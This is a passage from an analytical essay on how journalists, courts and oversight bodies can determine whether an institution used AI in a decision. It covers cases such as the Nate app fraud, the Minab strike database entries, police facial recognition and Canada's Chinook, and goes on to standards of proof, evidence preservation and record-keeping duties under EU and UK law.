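Later reporting pointed to a human source for the tariff formula. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reported that officials spent weeks preparing options, including more sophisticated ones, and that Trump chose this formula himself. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method his trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term, which ended almost two years before ChatGPT's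 release. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reported that Navarro had urged a formula based on trade deficits.

In 2026 the New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan published a book in which Trump and Navarro work out the rates together. Trump also tells an aide to search Google for foreign tariff rates he likes better than the official ones. Herald Business' account of the book, *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, does not mention a chatbot. A junior official may still have used one, but the formula can now be explained without one. In April 2025, searching Navarro's earlier work for the same idea would have been a better test than asking another chatbot.

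### Companies that claim too much AI

Sometimes the institution itself makes the false claim. Nate was an American shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases on other companies' websites. He raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. According to the indictment, the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

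The indictment over Nate's shopping app is only the prosecution's account, but the news site The Information had already reported in 2022 that people handled most of the app's purchases. Using the app was a poor test because customers would receive their orders whether software or people placed them. An investor could have settled the question by demanding the internal figure for purchases completed without a person, along with the raw logs. An outsider could have searched for contractors' online descriptions of the work, or timed purchases at different hours of the day. Fast responses at night suggest software, as with the rejection Derek Mobley received at 1:50 a.m., while slow and variable ones suggest people.

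Employers also have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI. That explanation sounds better to investors than falling sales or overhiring. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs in the US, uses the reasons employers give. It counted nearly 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2025, out of about 1.2 million in total.

New York State requires larger companies to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a checkbox to the form for cuts caused by "technological innovation or automation". Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. The companies included Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its office workforce. After Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October, Jassy said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

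The empty boxes cast doubt on the public claims but don't disprove them. A company might leave the box blank to avoid questions from unions and politicians, or could do so honestly if it is cutting jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. Better evidence would come from inside the affected team. If AI replaced its members, somebody should be able to identify the tool and show that it was running before they left and now does their tasks. If the tasks have moved to another office or stopped, the employer's explanation is probably wrong.

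### A database entry on Minab

A repeated claim can look like a confirmed one, especially when software repeats it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI and summarizes it automatically. In March 2026, its entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* stated that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error" at the school.

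The rest of the entry contradicts that sentence. The monitor classified the event as a hazard, its term for something that could cause harm but has not, and explained that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The software had apparently merged different stories into one event. All six sources were Italian-language articles, most about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or AI companies' policies. By the monitor's own summaries, only one, an opinion piece, blamed Claude for a targeting error that killed civilians.

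A second entry, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, blames Maven for the same strike and does not mention Claude. It also confuses Project Maven with the Maven Smart System. Later reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry made part of this entry look more accurate, but OECD's monitor can only restate what journalists have written.

In the AI Incident Database, human editors put "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title of *Incident 1492* and wrote only that Maven, reportedly integrated with Claude, was used in the campaign. But a program filled in the field for the main cause of the risk and chose "AI". Anyone who downloads the database to count accidents caused by AI would use that field and miss the word "purportedly". One of the two articles attached to the entry is a Guardian piece whose headline says that AI "got the blame".

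A reader can check such an entry by looking in the articles behind it for someone who saw the system being used or read a record of its use. The monitor's summaries of the six articles mention no such person. The OECD also warns on the page against reporting the information as its official view, so writing "according to the OECD" would be a second mistake.

### Facial recognition left out of police files

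AI can also affect a case without being mentioned in the file. In 2024, Washington Post reporters examined records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which American police had used facial recognition. Officers often concealed this in their reports, writing that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means" or that a witness had done so. In Miami, searches led to at least 186 arrests over four years, and the reporters found that only about one in 16 of the people arrested were told about the technology.

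Police departments usually reply that a match is only a tip, like an anonymous phone call, and that the case rests on what officers find afterwards. This argument is reasonable if they then find a fingerprint or the stolen goods, but much weaker if they next show the suspect's photo to a witness. The software searches a large collection of photos for the face most like the one on the security video, so if it picks the wrong person, that person probably looks a lot like the culprit. An honest witness may then choose the photo because of the same resemblance, although the two identifications look independent in the police report.

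A defence lawyer who reads only that a witness picked out the client has little reason to suspect that police used software. The most useful question is how the police first got the client's name. If the witness didn't know the client and no one phoned in a tip, something must have connected a face on a video to a name. Francisco Arteaga's lawyers knew about the facial recognition search in his case, so they could ask for information about it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide that information, including the software's error rates and the other candidates it had found.

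### Records that nobody kept

Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in 2024, uses a language model to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, fills in gaps and signs the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the software did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

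If a signed report says that a man "reached towards his waistband" and the video does not show it, the officer may have remembered it, or the model may have added it without the officer noticing. Only the first draft could show which. Without that draft, an officer challenged in court can blame the software, and nobody can prove otherwise. Departments could switch off the notice that AI had helped with a report, so its absence proved little. Axon's usage logs were better evidence, because they could show that an officer had generated a draft, though not what the draft contained.

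Utah began requiring a disclosure on AI-assisted police reports in 2025. Since January 2026, California has also required departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report and to record which footage the software used. Neither law can recover drafts that were already deleted, so some people will never learn which words in their police reports the software wrote.

Canada's visa files have the same gap. IRCC says that Chinook stores no data, to protect applicants' privacy, and that officers record their decisions in the main system. Each day the department deletes all the material Chinook generates. The applicants in *Mehrara* did not file the usual motion for missing documents, because there would have been nothing to produce. Justice Battista held that the missing material did not matter in their case but warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

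This makes the standard in another line of Canadian rulings hard to meet, because even an applicant with a good case would need some of the records that the department deletes. In a 2025 case described by Mondaq, the court wrote that an applicant needs "clear evidence" before an officer's use of Chinook can raise a question of fairness, and found no evidence that the officer had used it. The rule does filter out speculation. In an earlier case, an applicant argued that near-identical refusals for a whole family proved that the software had decided, but the court found a simpler explanation in the relatives' reliance on the same documents.

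### The wrong system, or the wrong person to ask

IRCC's statement that Chinook contains no AI is probably true, but someone who stopped there would miss another of the department's tools, which is much closer to machine learning than anything in Chinook. According to documents in *Mehrara*, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool scans incoming temporary visa applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past cases, such as those of students who turned out to have lied. An officer in a risk unit then decides whether to investigate, and approved risk indicators can appear on the visa officer's screen in Chinook.

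The department says that its analytics systems operate independently of Chinook and that experienced officers submit the indicators. Both statements can be true even if an algorithm first detected the pattern. Fatemah Mehrara's file had "N/A" in the field for risk indicators, and the visa officer testified that she did not know what they were, so the judge found that they had played no part in the refusal. But if the tool scanned every application, it must have scanned Mehrara's and flagged nothing. Outsiders would have found the second tool much sooner by asking which programs had processed the file, and in what order, than by asking whether Chinook was AI.

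A legal definition can have the same effect. New York City requires employers to publish a bias audit of hiring software, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18. The other 373 might have had no such software, decided that theirs was outside the law, or ignored the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17.

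Sometimes the people who answer questions do not know what their staff are using. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities testified that he had not known about ChatGPT's part in selecting grants. In January 2020, Toronto police denied using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches photos taken from the internet. In February they admitted that some officers had been using it since October 2019. The chief had only just found out and told them to stop. According to a later review, officers had used it in 84 investigations.

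The Toronto police's denial that they used Clearview was probably honest. Clearview let officers try the service for free, so a search of contracts would have supported the denial. The company knew more than the police chief about who was using the service. A reporter could have asked whether anyone had checked with the detectives or searched staff email for messages from Clearview.

### "A human decided"

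Justice Brown's ruling in *Haghshenas* contains both kinds of error. After calling Chinook AI, he held that the use of AI was "irrelevant", partly because an officer had made the decision. That holding is defensible for the court's purposes, because Canadian judges reviewing a visa refusal ask whether the officer's reasons are sound, regardless of who or what drafted them. But no one can tell from the officer's signature whether software shaped the refusal.

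Other judges on the same court have looked more closely at what the officer did. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two 2023 rulings by Justice Grammond. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Grammond found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside, though he did not object to standard phrases as such. In *Khosravi*, the officer had failed to respond to the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Grammond noted that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the file, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the officer's omission.

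An outsider can use the same comparison. If an officer's reasons mention something that appears only on page nine of a study plan, the officer, or something the officer used, must have read that page. If the reasons consist of stock sentences that the study plan contradicts, the officer may have seen only a summary. Such sentences are modest evidence, since officials used them in careless refusals long before Chinook.

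Applicants can win in court without establishing which system was used. The court set aside the refusal of Mehrara's application because the officer had ignored her explanation of why she wanted to study management, and it found no sufficient connection between that error and Chinook. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the case that court review is a poor way to learn which tools a government uses, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes in the law instead.

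### What each error costs

Blaming AI for something it did not do can protect the people who did it. Officials designed Robodebt and kept it going through years of public criticism. The commission called it "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Someone who blames the algorithm may look for a better one, but the scheme would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the division. The rumour that a chatbot wrote the tariff formula gave officials a similar way out. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reports that, in the week after the announcement, officials credited the formula to one another's offices, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said only that "someone else in the administration" had suggested it.

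A false claim about AI can also weaken later claims that have a better basis. The argument in *Haghshenas* rested on a mistaken idea of what Chinook was, and the department now cites the resulting ruling to Parliament as confirmation that an officer's use of the tool is irrelevant. Karas and Asadi read the ruling more narrowly, as a rejection of general objections that the applicant had not tied to a specific error. But a future applicant flagged by a real machine-learning system will have to explain why *Haghshenas* does not apply.

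When outsiders fail to notice that an institution used AI, most of the harm falls on the person affected. A defendant who doesn't know about a facial recognition search can't ask how often the software is wrong or who else it matched. Asylum seekers in Britain who aren't told about an AI summary can't point out that it left something out. The same fault can then recur in thousands of files, while each person treats it as one official's mistake and appeals alone.

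A missed use of AI is also harder to correct than a false accusation. An institution wrongly accused of using AI usually has the records to rebut the claim and a reason to do so, as IRCC did. If outsiders wrongly conclude that it used none, the only people who know otherwise may be those who benefit from the error. But an army may be unable to clear itself without revealing secrets, and a wrong entry in an incident database can stay there for years because nobody is responsible for correcting it.

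### Should outsiders lean towards suspicion?

Some people conclude from this that outsiders should presume AI was involved until the institution proves otherwise, because the institution has the logs and missing ones should count against it. That presumption would have led to the right answer about the Toronto police and the Miami arrests, but to the wrong one about Robodebt, Chinook and probably the tariff formula. At Minab, it would have rightly led outsiders to suspect Maven, but it would have led them to blame Claude just as readily.

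The opposite presumption, that people made the decision unless someone proves otherwise, lets an institution benefit from deleting its records, and it gets less plausible every year as AI spreads into ordinary office software. Its appeal is that human error is common and needs no special explanation. Nobody has measured how often outsiders make either error, and the rate can't be estimated from a handful of well-known cases, because journalists and courts notice some mistakes much more readily than others.

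A better approach is to let the costs determine what to do, and the evidence determine what to believe. If *p* is the probability that AI was involved, acting on the suspicion makes sense when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The reporter at the benefits office estimated a probability of about 64 percent that the tool had scored the claimant's claim. Suppose that publishing a false accusation would be four times as bad as failing to publish a true one. The threshold for publishing is then 4/5, or 80 percent, so the reporter should not run the headline. Now suppose the reporter is only deciding whether to help the claimant request her log. A pointless request wastes an hour, which the reporter judges to be a twentieth as bad as never finding out. The threshold for helping is 1/21, or about 5 percent, so the reporter should help her at once.

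The estimated harms are guesses, and the claimant, the office and the newspaper would each weigh them differently. But the example shows why one person can reasonably ask questions early and still wait for stronger evidence before making an accusation.

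## Standards of proof and record-keeping for oversight bodies

The reporter at the benefits office could set a different threshold for each decision. Courts and oversight bodies have less freedom, because law or established practice usually fixes how strong the evidence must be. The same weighing of harms helps explain these standards. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, wrongly ruling for either side is about equally bad, so the threshold is 1/2. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Putting that ratio into the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent, for a criminal conviction.

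### Four standards

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Who uses it | What a finding permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Give a sensible person reliable, consistent reasons to believe the claim | Most UN fact-finding missions; the International Criminal Court when it issues arrest warrants | A published finding, a call for a criminal investigation, an arrest |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | Make the claim more likely than not | Civil courts; some UN missions | An order to pay compensation |
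| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim highly probable | US courts in some civil cases | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, ending a parent's rights |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no reasonable doubt | Criminal courts | Conviction and punishment |

Judges rarely put numbers on standards of proof. When the American law professor C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed US federal judges for an article published in 1982, their answers averaged about 55 percent for the balance of probabilities, 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence, and 90 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt, though the judges disagreed widely. English civil courts do not use the clear and convincing standard.

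An oversight body can meet its standard of proof on one of the five questions but not on another. For example, an inquiry might find that an army probably used a system on a particular target, but make no finding about whether the system changed the decision to strike.

### "Reasonable grounds" in UN practice

Under the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) handbook for commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, these bodies don't have to establish guilt as a court does, and their choice of a standard of proof may depend on what information they can get. The commission on North Korea, set up in 2013, gave one of the fuller definitions of the "reasonable grounds" standard. It required a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, from which "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" that an incident had happened.

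This definition does not require a mission to rule out other explanations. In principle, two claims that can't both be true can each have reasonable grounds. In March 2026, for example, an outsider could have argued that there were reasonable grounds to believe that people at Minab had acted on an old record without AI, and also to believe that Maven had passed the record on.

Missions also apply the phrase to different questions. The Syria commission asked whether an incident had occurred, while the Darfur commission of 2004 asked whether a person might reasonably be suspected of taking part in a crime, which is a much lower bar than finding that the person did. A standard's name can also suggest a lower bar than the mission applied. OHCHR cites the mission on Israel's 2010 interception of an aid flotilla as an example of the balance of probabilities, yet its members had to feel "sure of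 their conclusions", which sounds much stricter. Readers need the mission's own definition as well as the name of its standard.

Whatever the standard of proof, investigators should try to corroborate each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources. One other source may be enough if the first is reliable and saw the events. This second source can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that match an account of torture. For a claim that software flagged a building, an officer who saw the recommendation and an expert who has examined the target file would be enough.

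If a government refuses to cooperate, missions interview people in neighbouring countries, invite witnesses abroad, and rely more on official statements. These methods could support the UN mission's war-crime finding on Minab, but they reveal little about software, since nearly everyone who saw it in use works for the institution.

### Saving evidence from the internet

Much of what outsiders find online later disappears or changes. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and Berkeley's law school wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which sets out how to collect such material so that others can rely on it. An investigator who saves a web page should keep its web address, its source code, an image of the whole page, and any embedded files with their metadata. They should also record who collected the page, when, and from which IP address.

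The investigator then calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone can check later whether the file is the one the investigator saved. A hash can't show that the page was accurate or that its apparent author wrote it, so the investigator also examines who published it, looks for technical signs of editing, and compares its content with other evidence.

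A screenshot of the White House's MAHA report could easily have missed the ChatGPT markers inside its links. The original file, kept with a hash and the time of collection, would be hard to dispute. A court will also want the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held the file. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* warns that information collected or preserved by unsound methods can't be treated as reliable for establishing facts.

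### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish how likely a claim is from how good the basis for that estimate is. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 percent. Analysts state their confidence (low, moderate or high) separately, and may not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

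The reporter estimates about a 64 percent chance that the tool scored the claimant's claim, which is "likely" in the directive's terms. The reporter has low confidence in this estimate because it depends mostly on one insider.

The low confidence matters to a body that uses the balance of probabilities. The claim passes at 64 percent, but halving the insider's likelihood ratio would lower the estimate to 47 percent and the claim would fail, so the finding would depend on a guess about one person's reliability. If the claimant's letter also carried the unexplained code, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds would rise from 1.8 to 10.8, or about 92 percent. Halving the insider's ratio would then lower the estimate only to about 84 percent, so the finding would be much safer.

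### What would meet each standard

The table below applies three of the standards to the benefits office. It is a synthesis, and no court or oversight body has published one like it.

| Question | Low: reasonable grounds | Middle: balance of probabilities | High: beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A tender for a scoring tool, and an employee who has seen one in the office | A signed contract and a later payment | Contract and delivery records that office and supplier confirm under oath |
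| Deployment | A user guide for her branch, and a caseworker there who remembers using the tool that spring | An invoice for scores produced at her branch in March | The branch's server logs for that day, with proof that nobody altered them |
| Case use | An insider's remark that "the computer flagged her", and an amendment extending the tool to claims like hers | The same evidence, and a code in her letter that appears mainly on scored claims | An authenticated log entry with her claim number and a score, from before the stop |
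| Influence | A caseworker who says high scores usually settled such cases, and staff instructions that agree | A score that came before the decision, a rule sending such scores to review, and nothing else in the file that called for one | Logs showing that software stopped the payment by itself, and a rerun in which a lower score leaves it in place |
| Identity | A product name in the award notice, and the same name in a leaked screenshot | The supplier's release notes for March, matching what the screenshot shows | A version code in the log entry that matches a preserved copy of the system |

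The first column follows OHCHR's rule that a reliable source with first-hand knowledge may need only one independent source in support, so each cell has two items with different origins. The tender and the user guide are official documents that show plans, and an employee provides evidence that the plan went ahead. For case use and influence, a person gives the account and a document supports it. The two sources for identity can agree on the product without establishing its version.

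To satisfy the balance of probabilities, the evidence must also outweigh the most likely innocent explanation. A contract and payment count against the possibility that the office cancelled the tender, the invoice against the possibility that the branch never switched the tool on, and the release notes against the possibility that the supplier had changed the version by March. The code in the letter makes a database match less likely. The caseworker might have stopped the payment anyway, so to show that the tool influenced the decision, the other grounds in the file for stopping it must be weak.

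To meet the standard in the last column, the evidence must leave no reasonable alternative and must itself be checked. Aksenova and Bergsmo, comparing criminal trials with fact-finding missions, note that trials require some degree of verification as well as the higher standard. The contract therefore needs witnesses under oath, the two kinds of log need protection from tampering, and the version code needs to match a preserved copy. The standard in the influence cell can be met only for an automatic decision. Nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision, so the effect of a score on it will rarely be certain enough for a criminal court. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard falls between the last two columns. An unauthenticated copy of the log entry, with no sign of tampering, might meet that standard for case use.

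### When the institution holds the records

Normally the person who makes a claim has to prove it, which is hard when the other side has the log. The law has three main ways to help. Courts can order the institution to hand over documents, as in discovery. They can also draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party that withheld or failed to keep evidence it should have had. Finally, the law can create a presumption, which treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it.

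An adverse inference can be ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose the office was required to keep its logs for a year, and the log for March is missing. The reporter estimates that such a log goes missing one time in twenty if the office's tool did not score the claim, and one time in five, by accident or on purpose, if it did. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds that the tool scored the claim rise from 1.8 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, a probability of about 88 percent. If the office routinely deleted its logs after a month, the missing log would still not be evidence either way.

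Courts also use adverse inferences to discourage people from destroying evidence, and an inference drawn for that purpose may go further than the probabilities justify. Under a rule in force since 2015, a US federal judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them, not if it was merely careless.

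International courts have faced the same problem when a state controls the evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not investigate on Albania's territory. The International Court of Justice allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", but the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The European Court of Human Rights goes further when someone dies in custody. Because only the authorities know what happened, it presumes they are responsible unless they give a satisfactory explanation.

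EU discrimination law offers a closer parallel to a secret score. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, employees could not tell how their individual pay supplements were calculated. The European Court of Justice held that they did not have to explain the formula. If they showed that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large group of workers, the employer had to prove that its opaque system did not discriminate.

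When a finding depends on a presumption, its wording should make that clear. An oversight body might write, for example, "The office failed to show that its tool did not score the claim." That finding may be enough for the claimant to win, but it is not evidence that the tool scored the claim, and a reporter would be wrong to present it as such.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses all of these devices. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

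The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

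Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dose that harms a patient. The directive would help her lawyers examine the model without first having to explain how it went wrong. It would help less in proving that the software had processed her data. She would probably need the hospital's records for that, but the directive's duty to disclose falls on the defendant, who will often be the manufacturer rather than the hospital.

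The woman whose benefits stopped would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination as such. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with a limited presumption that could also have applied to organisations using AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

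### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours the party relying on the computer. Previously, a 1984 statute required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded in 1997 that this requirement served no useful purpose. That year, the country's highest court ruled that a breath-test reading was admissible even though the machine's clock was wrong, because the clock did not affect the reading. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999.

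The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by what became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters across the UK were convicted in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

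To challenge Horizon's figures, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the error records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of its data. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. In a 2019 civil case, a judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon.

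How much the presumption contributed to this is debatable. The presumption only requires a defendant to raise some evidence of a fault, and an honest prosecutor would have disclosed the known errors. On that view, the disclosure failures caused most of the harm. But the presumption made those failures more dangerous, because the Post Office could use Horizon's figures to send people to prison without first proving that the system was reliable.

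A group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise in 2020. The party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults, error logs and records of changes. If those raised doubts, that party would have to prove the system was reliable enough for the purpose. Parliament quashed many remaining convictions by statute in 2024 but left the presumption in place. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It wanted to distinguish evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records, because applying new rules to every text message would slow ordinary trials.

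Under the EU directive, a system's complexity can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, whereas under the English presumption it gave subpostmasters more to disprove. The English rule also fits machine learning poorly, because a system can work as designed and still produce a risk score that is wrong about the person.

### Secrecy, and records that never existed

Institutions can reasonably object to presumptions and adverse inferences. An army's target log may reveal which sensors it has and who its informants are, and a company may lose its advantage if a rival sees its code. The records may never have existed, as Central Command's reply about the al-Rawi strike suggests. If nobody was required to record which software contributed to a target, it is unfair to infer that somebody is hiding the answer. An inference against Canada's immigration department over Chinook's deleted material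 could punish officials for following a policy meant to protect applicants.

A duty to keep records partly solves this problem. Under such a duty, a missing log is a breach rather than an unlucky gap, so it is much fairer to draw an inference from it. The institution need not publish the records. A judge or inspector with the right clearance can read the log in private and report only whether a system processed the target. The EU's top court took a similar approach to trade secrets in a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment. It ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

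A duty to keep records can't recover logs from past decisions, and officials who use a chatbot through a personal account will often leave no record with their employer. Private inspection also depends on having enough staff. The Government Accountability Office reports that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

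### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including helping to decide who gets essential public benefits. Suppliers must build high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people.

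None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the bodies writing technical standards were late. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards.

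Even after those dates, many older systems will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The Act as adopted in 2024 required those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 at the latest. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require a European army to log what a system like Maven recommended.

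A different part of the Act gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right covers decisions with a human in the loop. The amended list of dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone the right, so it formally began on August 2, 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce the right before then.

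Under the amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, are to request documents through the authority that supervises AI products, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any existing power to request documents directly from the company. A supplier that decides its listed system is not high-risk must write down its reasons, and the authorities can demand to see them. That record could be very useful to an auditor who suspects that the supplier classified its product this way to avoid the rules.

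### What a useful log would contain

Six months is short for someone who doesn't know that software was involved. If the claimant's payment stopped in March and she first heard of the tool in October, the office could lawfully have deleted her entry. The Act also sets few requirements for what most logs must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. From those fields, a defence lawyer could establish that the police ran a search, but not necessarily which version of the software they used.

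For the benefits office, a better log would have these fields:

| Field | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Claim number, and the time the system produced its output | Case use |
| The output exactly as staff saw it, and when a named user opened it | Case use and influence |
| The caseworker's provisional decision, entered before the output appears | Influence |
| The final decision, its time and the reasons | Influence |
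| Model version, prompt, cut-off and other settings | Identity |
| A hash of the model file, if the office or supplier has one | Identity |
| The input data and the date of each record | Influence, because someone could rerun the case |

The caseworker's provisional decision is the most valuable field in the record, but it takes the most work to collect. It comes close to showing what the caseworker would have decided without the tool, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. Staff would resent recording it for every claim, and some would enter whatever was quickest. An office could instead require it for a random sample of cases. It could then measure the tool's overall influence, but most claimants still wouldn't know whether the tool had influenced their own case.

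For a military target, the last row corresponds to the dates of the image and the database entry. At Minab, a reviewer with those two dates might have seen that the label was older than the school's fence.

### Labels on AI-generated intelligence

The disclosure Vice Admiral Whitworth described is a simpler kind of record. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which he led, was using AI so routinely that it created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

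If an analyst keeps a labelled product in a target file, the label is good evidence that AI contributed to the material on that target. The label doesn't show that an officer read the product or would have decided differently without it, and it identifies the system only if it includes a name and version. A label for AI-generated products may not cover one that an analyst wrote after software had picked out the building, so an unlabelled file would be weak evidence that no AI was involved. The NGA's label also might not appear on material from Central Command or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

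### Pressure from legislatures

A legislature can demand records that courts and reporters can't reach, and it controls money. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a condition to the annual defence bill to force the release of the Minab inquiry. It would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to 25 percent of his office's travel funds until he hands over several overdue items, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The items include unredacted investigations into civilian harm at Minab and in Yemen, with "all relevant supporting documents". Senators from both parties backed the provision.

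The supporting documents could matter more than the report. Readers of a summary might learn only that officers relied too heavily on AI, while the target file and Maven's logs could show what the software recommended and when. But the condition in the bill has no force unless the bill becomes law, and Senate Democrats blocked it in July in protest against the war, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest.

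Congress can obtain only what someone has written down. Crust News cites a July CNN report that the military had never ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike, though The Jerusalem Post describes that review as delayed. Investigators may also not have asked about software at all, as Airwars found with earlier assessments of civilian harm. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) therefore called for the investigation to cover the use of AI, as well as the intelligence and the precautions officers took. Legislators who want an account of AI use in the next strike would do better to attach conditions to the targeting software's budget and require logs before anyone uses it.
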